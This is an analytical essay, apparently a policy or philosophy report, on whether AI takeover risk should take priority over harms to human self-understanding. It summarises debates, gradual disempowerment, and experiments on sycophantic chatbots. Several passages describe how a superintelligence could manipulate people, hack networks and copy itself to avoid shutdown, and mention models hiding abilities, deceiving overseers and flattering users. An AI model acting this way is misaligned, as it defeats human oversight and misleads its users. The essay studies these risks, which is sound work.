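Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Those who would dismiss the risk therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than those who take it seriously. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse.

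Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. It exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on risk.

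If the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the lives at stake, NASA's target for seven people would become roughly 1 in 100 trillion for eight billion people. Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely, and such a rule would forbid almost anything that someone claimed might end the world. Price replies that this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, isn't relevant here because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

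However, this reply makes the argument depend on the experts who supply those probabilities. Floridi would say that they have no grounds for them, and that even a low threshold has to be met. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence, and Price concedes that the link between expert and danger is less direct in this case. His argument is stronger against *Nature*, which dismissed the worry without the expertise to rule it out. His rule also doesn't show that takeover should come first, because a risk can be serious enough to need attention without taking priority, and Price himself wants people to work on both short-term and long-term risks.

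### Hinton's remark about Gebru

On CNN in May 2023, an interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had given more support to earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI group and lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Hinton answered that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than humans and taking over.

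Some of the criticism concerned Hinton's conduct. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he hadn't spoken out while he worked at Google. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), she called it a privilege to skip over the discrimination and hate that hurt people now and "worry about something farther off". Her complaint may be fair, but it doesn't show which danger is greater.

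In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, objected to the ranking itself. She found it stunning that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, given how acutely Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." Whittaker seems to call a harm existential if it threatens the lives of the people it affects, while Hinton means a threat to everybody at once, so both could be right. She also saw no evidence that large models have a spark of consciousness, but the case for worrying about takeover doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

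The remark also bothered people who take future risks seriously. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In The Boston Globe, they praised Hinton for warning about future risks but said people should avoid rhetoric like this because talk of larger risks shouldn't divert attention from present harms.

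Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that Hinton later clarified his position. He still thought takeover was the more serious threat to humanity, but said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". So he gives takeover more moral weight, but not absolute priority.

Gebru's subject is also closer to identity than the CNN exchange suggests. When researchers prompted the early language model GPT-2 with "the man worked as", it described a car salesman, but when they prompted it with "the woman worked as", it described a prostitute. Systems like this can affect a person's social identity.

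### Alexander's reply to Acemoglu

In a similar dispute in 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the *Washington Post* that people should recognise the costs AI already imposes and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present danger is no evidence against future danger. He gave the example of climate change, which already contributes to hurricanes, and said this is no reason to think it won't cause famine by 2100.

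Alexander complained that Acemoglu's article contained no argument except that AI does bad things now. This is a little unfair, because a passage he quotes also argues that almost all progress in AI so far concerned narrow tasks and had little to do with general intelligence. A reader called Eugene Norman extended this argument in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, writing that future climate change is the present kind accelerated, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. This objection resembles Floridi's remark about climbing a tree to reach the moon, and the comparison with climate change doesn't answer it. But the objection was stronger in 2021, when most AI systems did one job, than it is now that chatbots write, program and plan.

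Alexander also denied that the two worries compete. Research that makes AI decisions easier to understand could reveal how a parole algorithm works and, later, whether a much stronger system is hiding its real goals. In a follow-up, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, he observed that Acemoglu's complaint would sound strange on other subjects, since nobody says we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war. If the Long-Term Future Fund stopped paying for work on long-term AI risk, he expected it to switch to pandemics or nuclear war, not to near-term AI projects.

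An argument's strangeness is weak evidence against it, and Alexander himself remembered a counterexample, an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to social support instead. His point about funders is better, but if he is right, it also weakens the case for putting takeover first, because nobody needs to rank the dangers if work on them doesn't compete for the same money.

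### "Don't build one"

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one", which he calls "straightforward". Soares agrees and wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence, but he would probably not describe this as straightforward.

Blake Richards and colleagues develop the objection in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, fully automate the economy, let it have weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at each point. Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans while it depended on them, as humans depend on plants for oxygen.

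Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence is built offer little protection. Such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, hack into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

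Much of this assessment follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a system is better than people at nearly everything, it can presumably stop them from switching it off. But the first system that tries to escape may be very good at hacking but unable to run a power station, in which case the later checkpoints could matter a lot. Hinton himself thinks AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. The labs' refusal to pause in 2023 is also limited evidence, since companies that won't pause before an accident might do so after one.

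Even if the checkpoints argument succeeds, it doesn't make takeover a low priority. Someone has to work out where the checkpoints are, find ways to recognise dangerous systems, and persuade companies and governments to stop. This is much of the work that people who put takeover first want done.

A related objection is that AI endangers humanity only through human weaknesses such as recklessness and poor judgement, so people could prevent a catastrophe by reducing those weaknesses, which they have reason to do anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which weaknesses matter may require studying takeover scenarios, and that people may never overcome them well enough. The second point is also a problem for anyone who wants to protect judgement first, because if people will always judge badly under pressure, they need precautions that work even when they do.

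### Are harms to the self recoverable?

People who put takeover first rarely discuss identity. They usually accept that present harms are real but think a society can recover from them, as it couldn't from a takeover. Alexander comes closest to arguing for this. He points out that critics could have made the same accusations against older technologies, since electricity put lamplighters out of work and the printing press spread misinformation. He tentatively thinks that new technologies all have bad side effects but will probably be worth it anyway. However, he was writing about jobs, surveillance and public debate, not how people see themselves.

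The comparison with printing supports less than it seems to. Societies adapted to the effects of the printing press rather than undoing them, and they now judge the result by standards that printing helped to form. This matters especially for self-understanding, because people who come to see themselves less accurately may not notice that they have anything to recover from. Members of Vallor's audience who tell her that they too only generate expected patterns of language don't seem to feel any loss. A chatbot can also answer its users individually and flatter them, which a printing press can't do.

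The woman who gave up her job because a chatbot praised her business plan can perhaps find another, but the deaths that the United Nations panel links to sycophantic chatbots are irreversible. Society can recover from such cases, but not from extinction. It might still become dependent on a technology in ways that are hard to undo. *Big bang, low bar* quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning that decisions about technology made now may heavily constrain later ones. For example, a school system that had relied on AI tutors for thirty years might have few teachers left who could work without them.

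Ord's account of existential risk includes unrecoverable dystopias as well as extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues note, although they set dystopias aside because the present debate is mostly about extinction. If the society of contented consumers that Floridi fears became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. People who put takeover first because it is irreversible would then have the same reason to worry about some harms to the self.

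There are better arguments for recoverability than the comparison with printing. Companies can retrain chatbots, children don't inherit their parents' self-conceptions at birth, and people can come to value what a technology displaced, as they did with home cooking. Most importantly, people who are alive and in control can at least try to recover. The claim that harms to the self are *more* recoverable than a takeover is therefore easy to defend, but these arguments don't show that people would recover or how long it would take. Even a recoverable harm keeps hurting people until someone deals with it, and it may become harder to repair in the meantime. None of the writers cited here who put takeover first has estimated how much harm waiting would do.

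## The case for pursuing both together

The cost of waiting matters only if one of the two problems has to wait. People who hold the both-together view say that neither does, but they say it for different reasons. Four claims often run together:

1. There is room for both. For this to be true, money, attention and skilled people must be plentiful enough that work on one danger takes little from the other.
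2. Both dangers have the same causes, such as commercial pressure and weak accountability. These causes would have to explain a large part of each danger, since almost any two modern problems have some cause in common.
3. The loss of self-direction is itself a route to the loss of human control. This needs a believable path from what chatbots and feeds do to individuals to what happens to humanity's power as a whole.
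4. The same measures reduce both dangers. Somebody has to be able to name the measures and show that they work on each.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, two problems can have the same cause but need different remedies, as when a landlord's neglect leads to both a damp bedroom and a broken lift.

### Is there room?

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called people who wanted to focus on existing AI "presentists" and people who wanted to focus on much more advanced AI "futurists". He thought arguing with each other was a poor use of their time. He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from "societalists", who care about its effects on society and include both presentists and futurists. According to Baum, the two groups could work together to make more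 AI researchers care about the effects of their work, support research on safer design, and press for policy that covers both kinds of AI.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argue that people who worry about the long term should look at the present, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People who worry about the present could, in turn, use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning. For example, someone who studies children's use of chatbots might want to know how persuasive chatbots will be when those children are adults.

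Both camps may also overlook some important work. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the two-way split leads researchers to neglect the long-term effects of AI that already exists, such as a gradual change in what people expect to keep private. Effects on self-understanding belong in this neglected group. If few people from either camp study them, a new project on them may not take anyone away from takeover research, at least at first.

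These are good reasons for the camps to talk to each other, but they don't show that there is enough money for both. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, come closer to the question of resources when they observe that the quarrel would seem strange to professional risk managers. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could end its business. A competent board works on both problems, even if different executives raise them.

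One proposal is to place AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Human extinction through runaway AI is tentatively rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, while bias is rated extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. Responses should be proportionate to each risk and should fit together. An organisation can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly tolerate it. A government could therefore acknowledge that takeover is a real risk and still decide to do nothing about it this year.

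The comparison with a company only partly holds, because a board has one budget and roughly one aim, while the people in the AI debate share neither. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge much of this. They quote the AI researcher Mark Riedl's point that funding and attention are limited, and they accept that if attention is scarce enough, it might be right to suppress some approaches. They also doubt that the harshest critics would fill in a matrix. The linguist Emily Bender says that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology grounded in eugenics. Someone who believes that won't campaign alongside people focused on existential risk just because there is money for both.

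### The same causes

In their essay for The Boston Globe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini call for attention to both dangers and argue that the structural factors that could make AI a threat to civilisation already underlie surveillance, propaganda, discrimination and job losses. Companies have an incentive to put their own interests, or those of their political allies, ahead of everyone else's, and those that race to turn research models into products won't make sure the products are safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore see both dangers as part of a single field, the study of how to fit AI into society in a way that serves human well-being.

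They don't mention identity, but their argument extends to it easily. A chatbot that flatters its users may keep more of them than one that tells them their business plans are weak. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) also looks for common ground in AI governance. Loi and his colleagues take risks on every time scale seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of speculation about superhuman systems.

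Commercial pressure probably makes both dangers worse, but removing this shared cause wouldn't remove either. A public laboratory with no shareholders could still build a powerful system and specify its goal badly. A charity could also produce a sycophantic chatbot if it trained the chatbot on users' approval.

The charity's chatbot suggests another common cause, the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want. Its developers want helpful answers but reward the ones users like, so they partly get flattery, which is the Midas problem on a small scale. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether such failures in present systems are small demonstrations of the trouble people might one day have with advanced AI, or whether extending them that far is unwarranted. The flattery supports the first step of the argument that AI could take over, that goals are hard to specify,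 but not the later steps, because a sycophantic chatbot doesn't resist retraining.

### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

If harms to the self could lead to a loss of human control, people who put takeover first would have to care about those harms by their own standards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers one way to argue that they could. The usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent system acting against humanity, causes extinction or irreversible decline. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as an example of how people separate existential risks from social ones without asking whether one could become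 the other.

The process has four stages. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a mistake in one AI system. It then spreads to connected systems, as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Next, the effects reinforce each other, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that breaks under rising pressure.

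Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants are everywhere and act as both companions and advisers. Unlike an advertisement, an assistant can keep influencing a person and adapt to their reactions, and a first successful manipulation makes the next one easier. Fake material is so common that public debate has almost stopped working. People censor themselves when they think somebody may be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

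Harms to the self matter in this scenario mainly because they make other damage harder to repair. Citizens who can't agree on what has happened will find it hard to agree on a remedy. But the scenario also includes pathogens that people have made deadlier with AI and attacks on national power grids, which anyone would consider disasters. Without these, manipulation and self-censorship might make a society worse for a long time, but it is less clear that they would cause it to collapse.

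The hypothesis also depends on how fast a society recovers. Damage accumulates only while each year's disruptions reduce resilience by more than people restore. Kasirzadeh compares AI harms to greenhouse gases, which build up because each emission adds to the last. People's judgement may not work like this, since someone who falls for one fake video may be harder to fool with the next. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but assumes in the scenario that they don't keep up with the damage.

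### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs neither a collapse nor a system that seeks power. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which obliges them to look after people to some extent.
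3. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, the systems depend on people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

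The second step matters most because people easily overlook how being needed protects them. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If most income went to AI systems or their owners, companies would have much less reason to make what ordinary people need. A state funded by taxes on AI profits doesn't need its citizens' work, so it has less reason to give them a say.

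Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear too. AI systems weaken this safeguard because they can produce ideas, pass them on and increasingly consume them. Nobody has to force this change on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people lack easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding, all of which an AI companion can supply. AI can also take the place of therapists, teachers and colleagues.

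A manager might let an AI system choose her firm's suppliers because it chooses better than she does. A rival firm that still checked every decision would be slower and lose customers. At home, she might get her news from an AI assistant, ask it how to vote and talk to it when she is lonely. She would have good reasons for each of these decisions. But if almost everybody did the same, people might have little influence left and no easy way to get it back, even though no AI system had rebelled.

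The early stages of disempowerment could be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They cite Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment, because these cultures are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

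The argument is stronger on the loss of influence than on the loss of self-direction. A worker with excellent judgement and a clear sense of who she is still loses bargaining power when a machine can do her job for less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) even reverses the causal order in its account of gradual loss of control, with AI displacing workers first and people losing autonomy as a result. If so, much of the remedy is to make sure people can meet their needs, which has little to do with how a chatbot talks. Loss of self-direction could still matter a great deal by making people less willing or able to resist. Protecting people's judgement therefore probably helps against gradual disempowerment, but disempowerment could still happen even if people's judgement stayed sound.

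### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts implausible because in both, society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He also complains that their accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

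Jedlička adds that people react to what they believe about a situation, which may differ from the facts. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could. He calls such a break, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than its arrival, a social singularity. It would mean that current trends don't simply continue, but it might involve serious conflict.

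Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that people and firms who keep humans involved will lose out to those who don't, and that the growing power of AI companies will make collective action harder. The first point is strongest when each firm acts alone. A factory that shortened its working day might have lost business to its rivals, but a law covering all of them removed that disadvantage. Countries find it much harder to impose rules on each other than on their own factories, so competition between countries could still produce the result that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

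Jedlička's objection also depends on people noticing what is happening and interpreting it well enough to respond. Harms to self-understanding would make that harder. He lists attachment and reactance (the urge to push back when something threatens one's freedom) among the forces that will shape events. These could conflict, since someone who feels threatened by AI at work may also fight to keep an AI companion.

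None of this shows how likely gradual disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. A funder could conclude that the problem is neglected and pay for more research, or that the money would achieve little.

### Which measures serve both?

Stix and Maas suggest that the camps should agree on what to do and leave aside why. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. It suits cases where people need to act on a practical problem but are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example.

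They use historical examples to argue for a united front. In 2003 a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature. Opponents of anti-ballistic missile systems, by contrast, kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. A few selected cases can't show that unity made the difference, but it seems unlikely to have done harm.

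One of their proposed areas of agreement is close to the subject of identity. They want policies that protect citizens from hidden attempts to shape their behaviour and values. One camp would support these policies because companies and governments already nudge people this way, and the other because a future government might use such methods to make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may break down when circumstances change, and that nobody will know in advance where. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy. The worst case is an agreement on something as vague as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits no one to anything. The claim about shared measures therefore has to be tested on specific ones.

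Tests for sycophancy and manipulation can serve both concerns. Testers could show a chatbot the same weak business plan many times, sometimes presenting it as their own and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the answers. A large difference would suggest flattery. People who worry about takeover also care about persuasion, because a system could use it to get humans to act for it. But they need to know how persuasive the system can be and whether it would deceive its overseers. A blunt chatbot might pass the flattery test and fail tests of persuasion and deception, so developers would have to run both kinds.

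Incident reporting, in which companies tell a regulator about harms and near misses, also helps with both problems, though unevenly. Companies can report a specific event, such as an AI agent copying itself out of a test environment or a death that follows a chatbot's bad advice. But if a teenager gradually stops making decisions without an AI assistant over three years, there is no single incident to report. Detecting such harms requires long-term studies of users.

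Independent audits are perhaps the easiest measure for both camps to support. Sætra and Danaher name them as a possible basis for a truce of convenience, even with critics who reject the idea of existential risk. A single law could give auditors access to a company's models and records to look for either danger. Auditors would still have to divide their time, since finding out whether an app makes its users dependent takes psychologists and months of observation, and finding out whether a model hides its abilities takes computer scientists.

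These three measures overlap because they mostly give outsiders information, and outsiders can use the same access to answer different questions. Measures that penalise or restrict companies overlap less.

Liability deals with present harms better than it deals with takeover. It compensates people who are harmed and gives companies a reason to avoid harming them, although a user would find it hard to prove in court that a chatbot had distorted her view of herself. After a takeover, there would be no court to award damages. Liability also gives a company no extra financial reason to prevent accidents larger than one that would bankrupt it. It could still reduce the risk of takeover by making companies more careful about smaller accidents with similar causes.

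Compute thresholds, which apply rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, address the concern about takeover almost exclusively. They cover the most capable systems, while a companion app can run on a fairly small model. Swoboda and colleagues recount that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the largest models partly because smaller, specialised ones might be just as disruptive. Rules based on where people use AI can cover companions or schools, but they may miss a system that is dangerous whatever its intended use.

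Limits on the design of AI companions might forbid characters that beg a user not to log off, or romantic companions for children. Such limits would protect users' sense of self but do nothing to stop an AI system that seeks power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about culture, they might also slow gradual disempowerment a little, though they wouldn't prevent job losses. The limits therefore serve both concerns only if loss of self-direction is a route to loss of control.

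The two concerns can conflict over the open release of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needed to run it. Once the weights are public, people can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. This gives people who fear takeover a strong reason to restrict the release of very capable models, even though open models also help outside researchers learn about safety.

Openly releasing AI models could both help and harm people's sense of self. Someone could remove a model's safeguards and turn it into a companion that exploits lonely people. But people could also run assistants that only they control, and psychologists could study the model without a company's permission. If Floridi is right that a few companies with little competition are undermining autonomy, a rule that lets only those companies control the best models could reduce the dangers of open release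 but make that problem worse. Stix and Maas hope the camps can agree on more caution in publishing AI research, but agreement is easier to imagine on a single risky paper than on a model that thousands of people want to use.

Some measures that address one concern do nothing for the other, though they don't conflict with it. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which someone worried about existential risk might think ineffective. Cleaning the data doesn't hinder work on preventing takeover, except that it costs money.

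### Would fixing human failings cover both?

Someone might try to address the human weaknesses behind all the dangers instead of looking for shared measures one at a time. A hospital may give an AI system too much control out of the same complacency that leads a widower to believe everything his chatbot tells him. This idea underlies what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, the objection that AI endangers humanity only through human weaknesses.

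Frailty here includes limited knowledge, bias, selfishness and recklessness, in organisations as well as individuals. It can affect how people design, use and regulate AI. If the argument worked, a funder could spend everything on present human failings and deal with AI takeover at no extra cost.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing such failings would prevent many serious harms, but they find the argument incomplete because AI might endanger humanity even without these failings. Several researchers who don't know of each other could each publish something harmless, and the combination could be dangerous even though none of them was reckless or foolish. A defender can reply that not foreseeing the combination is also a failing. But then every technological disaster counts as the result of a failing, and nobody can use the argument to decide what to fix without also studying takeover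 scenarios.

They also point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of neural networks, disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. At least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that people will recognise their own failings in time.

The argument also has a weakness concerning identity and self-understanding. Most people like others to agree with them, and sycophantic chatbots take advantage of this. Courses in critical thinking are unlikely to remove that preference, but developers can change the chatbot. Treating the problem as a human failing could leave users responsible for defending themselves against a product designed to please them.

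### "Do both" is not a budget

A funder who accepts everything above still has to decide how much to spend on each danger. Under Sætra and Danaher's principle of proportionality, the response should match the level of risk, but people disagree about that level. Floridi would take runaway AI off Sætra and Danaher's risk matrix, while Soares would rate it both likely and catastrophic. Floridi and Soares could therefore follow the same procedure faithfully and arrive at opposite budgets.

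Shared measures make the choice easier only for some funders. Suppose that another dollar spent on work devoted to the self does an amount of good u, and another dollar on work devoted to takeover does v. A dollar spent on audits does a fraction a of the first amount and a fraction b of the second, so it is worth

au + bv.

Audits are the best use of the dollar only if this is more than both u and v. If u and v are equal, audits that are 60% as effective as dedicated work on each danger are worth 1.2 times as much as dedicated work on either. But if a funder thinks v is a hundred times u, the same audits are worth only about 0.61v, and the dollar is better spent on takeover alone. A funder who thinks u is a hundred times v will prefer to spend it on harms to identity and self-understanding. Shared measures therefore appeal most to people who already think another dollar would do about as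 much good in either field, and the case for pursuing both together gives others no reason to think so.

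## How well the harms to identity and self-understanding are established

The benefit of spending more to protect people's sense of self depends on how much smart technologies are harming it. Floridi and Vallor rely mostly on examples and anecdotes. Psychologists and computer scientists have since run experiments on thousands of people, and two chatbot companies have published figures from their own records.

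A randomised experiment can show that a technology causes a change, because chance decides who gets which version. Usage data show how often something happens to real users, but not whether the technology caused it. To establish a harm, either kind of evidence must also show that people end up with a less accurate picture of themselves, or less able to correct it.

A smart technology might harm people's identity and self-understanding by classifying them, flattering them or writing for them. People might also become attached to it or leave their decisions to it.

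### Being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike most other things we classify, respond to being classified. A woman who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may reinterpret her past in its terms and start to behave as expected. Doctors who observe her then revise their idea of the condition, which affects the next patient. Hacking called this the looping effect, and multiple personality disorder was one of his main examples. Online profiling could complete the loop much faster. A shopping site infers that a man cares about the environment, shows him advertisements for green products and updates his profile when he clicks.

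*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found in four studies that people who saw an advertisement they believed had been chosen because of their online behaviour adjusted their view of themselves to match the label it implied. The new self-image then affected what they intended to buy and other behaviour related to the label. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* gives the example of people feeling more environmentally conscious after an advertisement for a green product, and reports that one of the experiments involved 188 students.

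The effect appeared only when people realised that the advertiser had inferred something about them. Floridi says that people rarely notice recommendation systems. If that is right, this mechanism can't explain how unnoticed profiling would change people. The effect also depended on the label fitting people's past behaviour, so the advertisement may have made some people's self-image more accurate by telling them something true about themselves that they had underrated.

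Summers and colleagues therefore show that a profile can change a self-image, but not that it distorts one. They also cover only the half of Hacking's loop in which the label affects the person. The fear in the Schirn essay, that people become what their profile describes and then stop changing, concerns the whole loop over many years.

### Being flattered

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot takes her side, so she becomes more certain that she is right and doesn't apologise. She likes the answer, so she trusts the chatbot more and returns to it. If its developers train it on users' ratings, a high rating from her also makes the next version more likely to flatter users.

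Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested most of these steps in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had decided that they were. The 11 AI models they tested said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases on average. In the expanded version, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or something illegal.

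In one experiment on the effects of flattery, 804 participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read an AI response that either took the writer's side or didn't. Those who read the flattering response rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about one and a half points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

In another experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but still clear. Participants with the flattering chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right than the other group and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. From the published confidence intervals, I estimate that these differences are about 0.6 and 0.25 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is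 sizeable for one conversation. The flattered participants' stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was also 13% higher, and they called it objective and fair about as often as the other group did theirs.

The live experiment, however, compared flattery with harsh criticism rather than with neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from the critic making people doubt themselves. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. But because chance decided who got which chatbot, the two groups should have been equally right on average. If they ended up a full point apart, at least one group misjudged itself, although the experiment can't show which. Participants also reported only what they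 intended to do, not what they later did.

The effects of flattery also seem to go beyond a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), including a three-week study of a representative sample of Americans. By the end of the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their contact with real people. When participants could choose among response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

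These results concern relationships more than self-image, but friends often correct a person's mistaken view of herself. The woman with the weak business plan stopped asking the friends who had doubts, and the three-week study suggests that roughly the same change could happen more widely.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A label saying that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Knowing about the flattery apparently doesn't help people much in correcting for it, which supports changing the chatbot over educating its users.

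Developers may fear that users will leave a franker chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot lower for respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5), but they exchanged about as many messages with it, averaging 3.57 per discussion against 3.28. These conversations were short, though, and Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that users would choose the franker chatbot again the next day.

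### Being written for

A writing assistant could change people's views by suggesting words they might not have chosen. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence has to make the next one fit it, and may come to believe the argument because they now think of it as their own.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant configured to argue one way or the other. Independent judges found that the assistant influenced the opinions in the posts, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards showed that it had shifted their own opinions too. In a 2024 preprint, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others reported that biased autocomplete suggestions similarly shifted people's opinions on societal issues.

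This evidence is causal, but the opinions may not have mattered much to the people who held them. Many people have never thought hard about whether social media is good for society. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews earlier work of this kind, reports that weak attitudes change more easily than implicit biases do, and that longer suggestions may influence opinions more. A person could change her mind about social media after using an assistant and still describe her character and values as before.

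An AI assistant that favors one view may still reduce its user's autonomy. Newspapers and friends change people's opinions too, but a reader knows that an editorial is somebody else's argument. A user who doesn't notice the assistant's bias can't discount its suggestions as he would an editorial. His new opinion then lacks some authenticity, even if the opinion is trivial.

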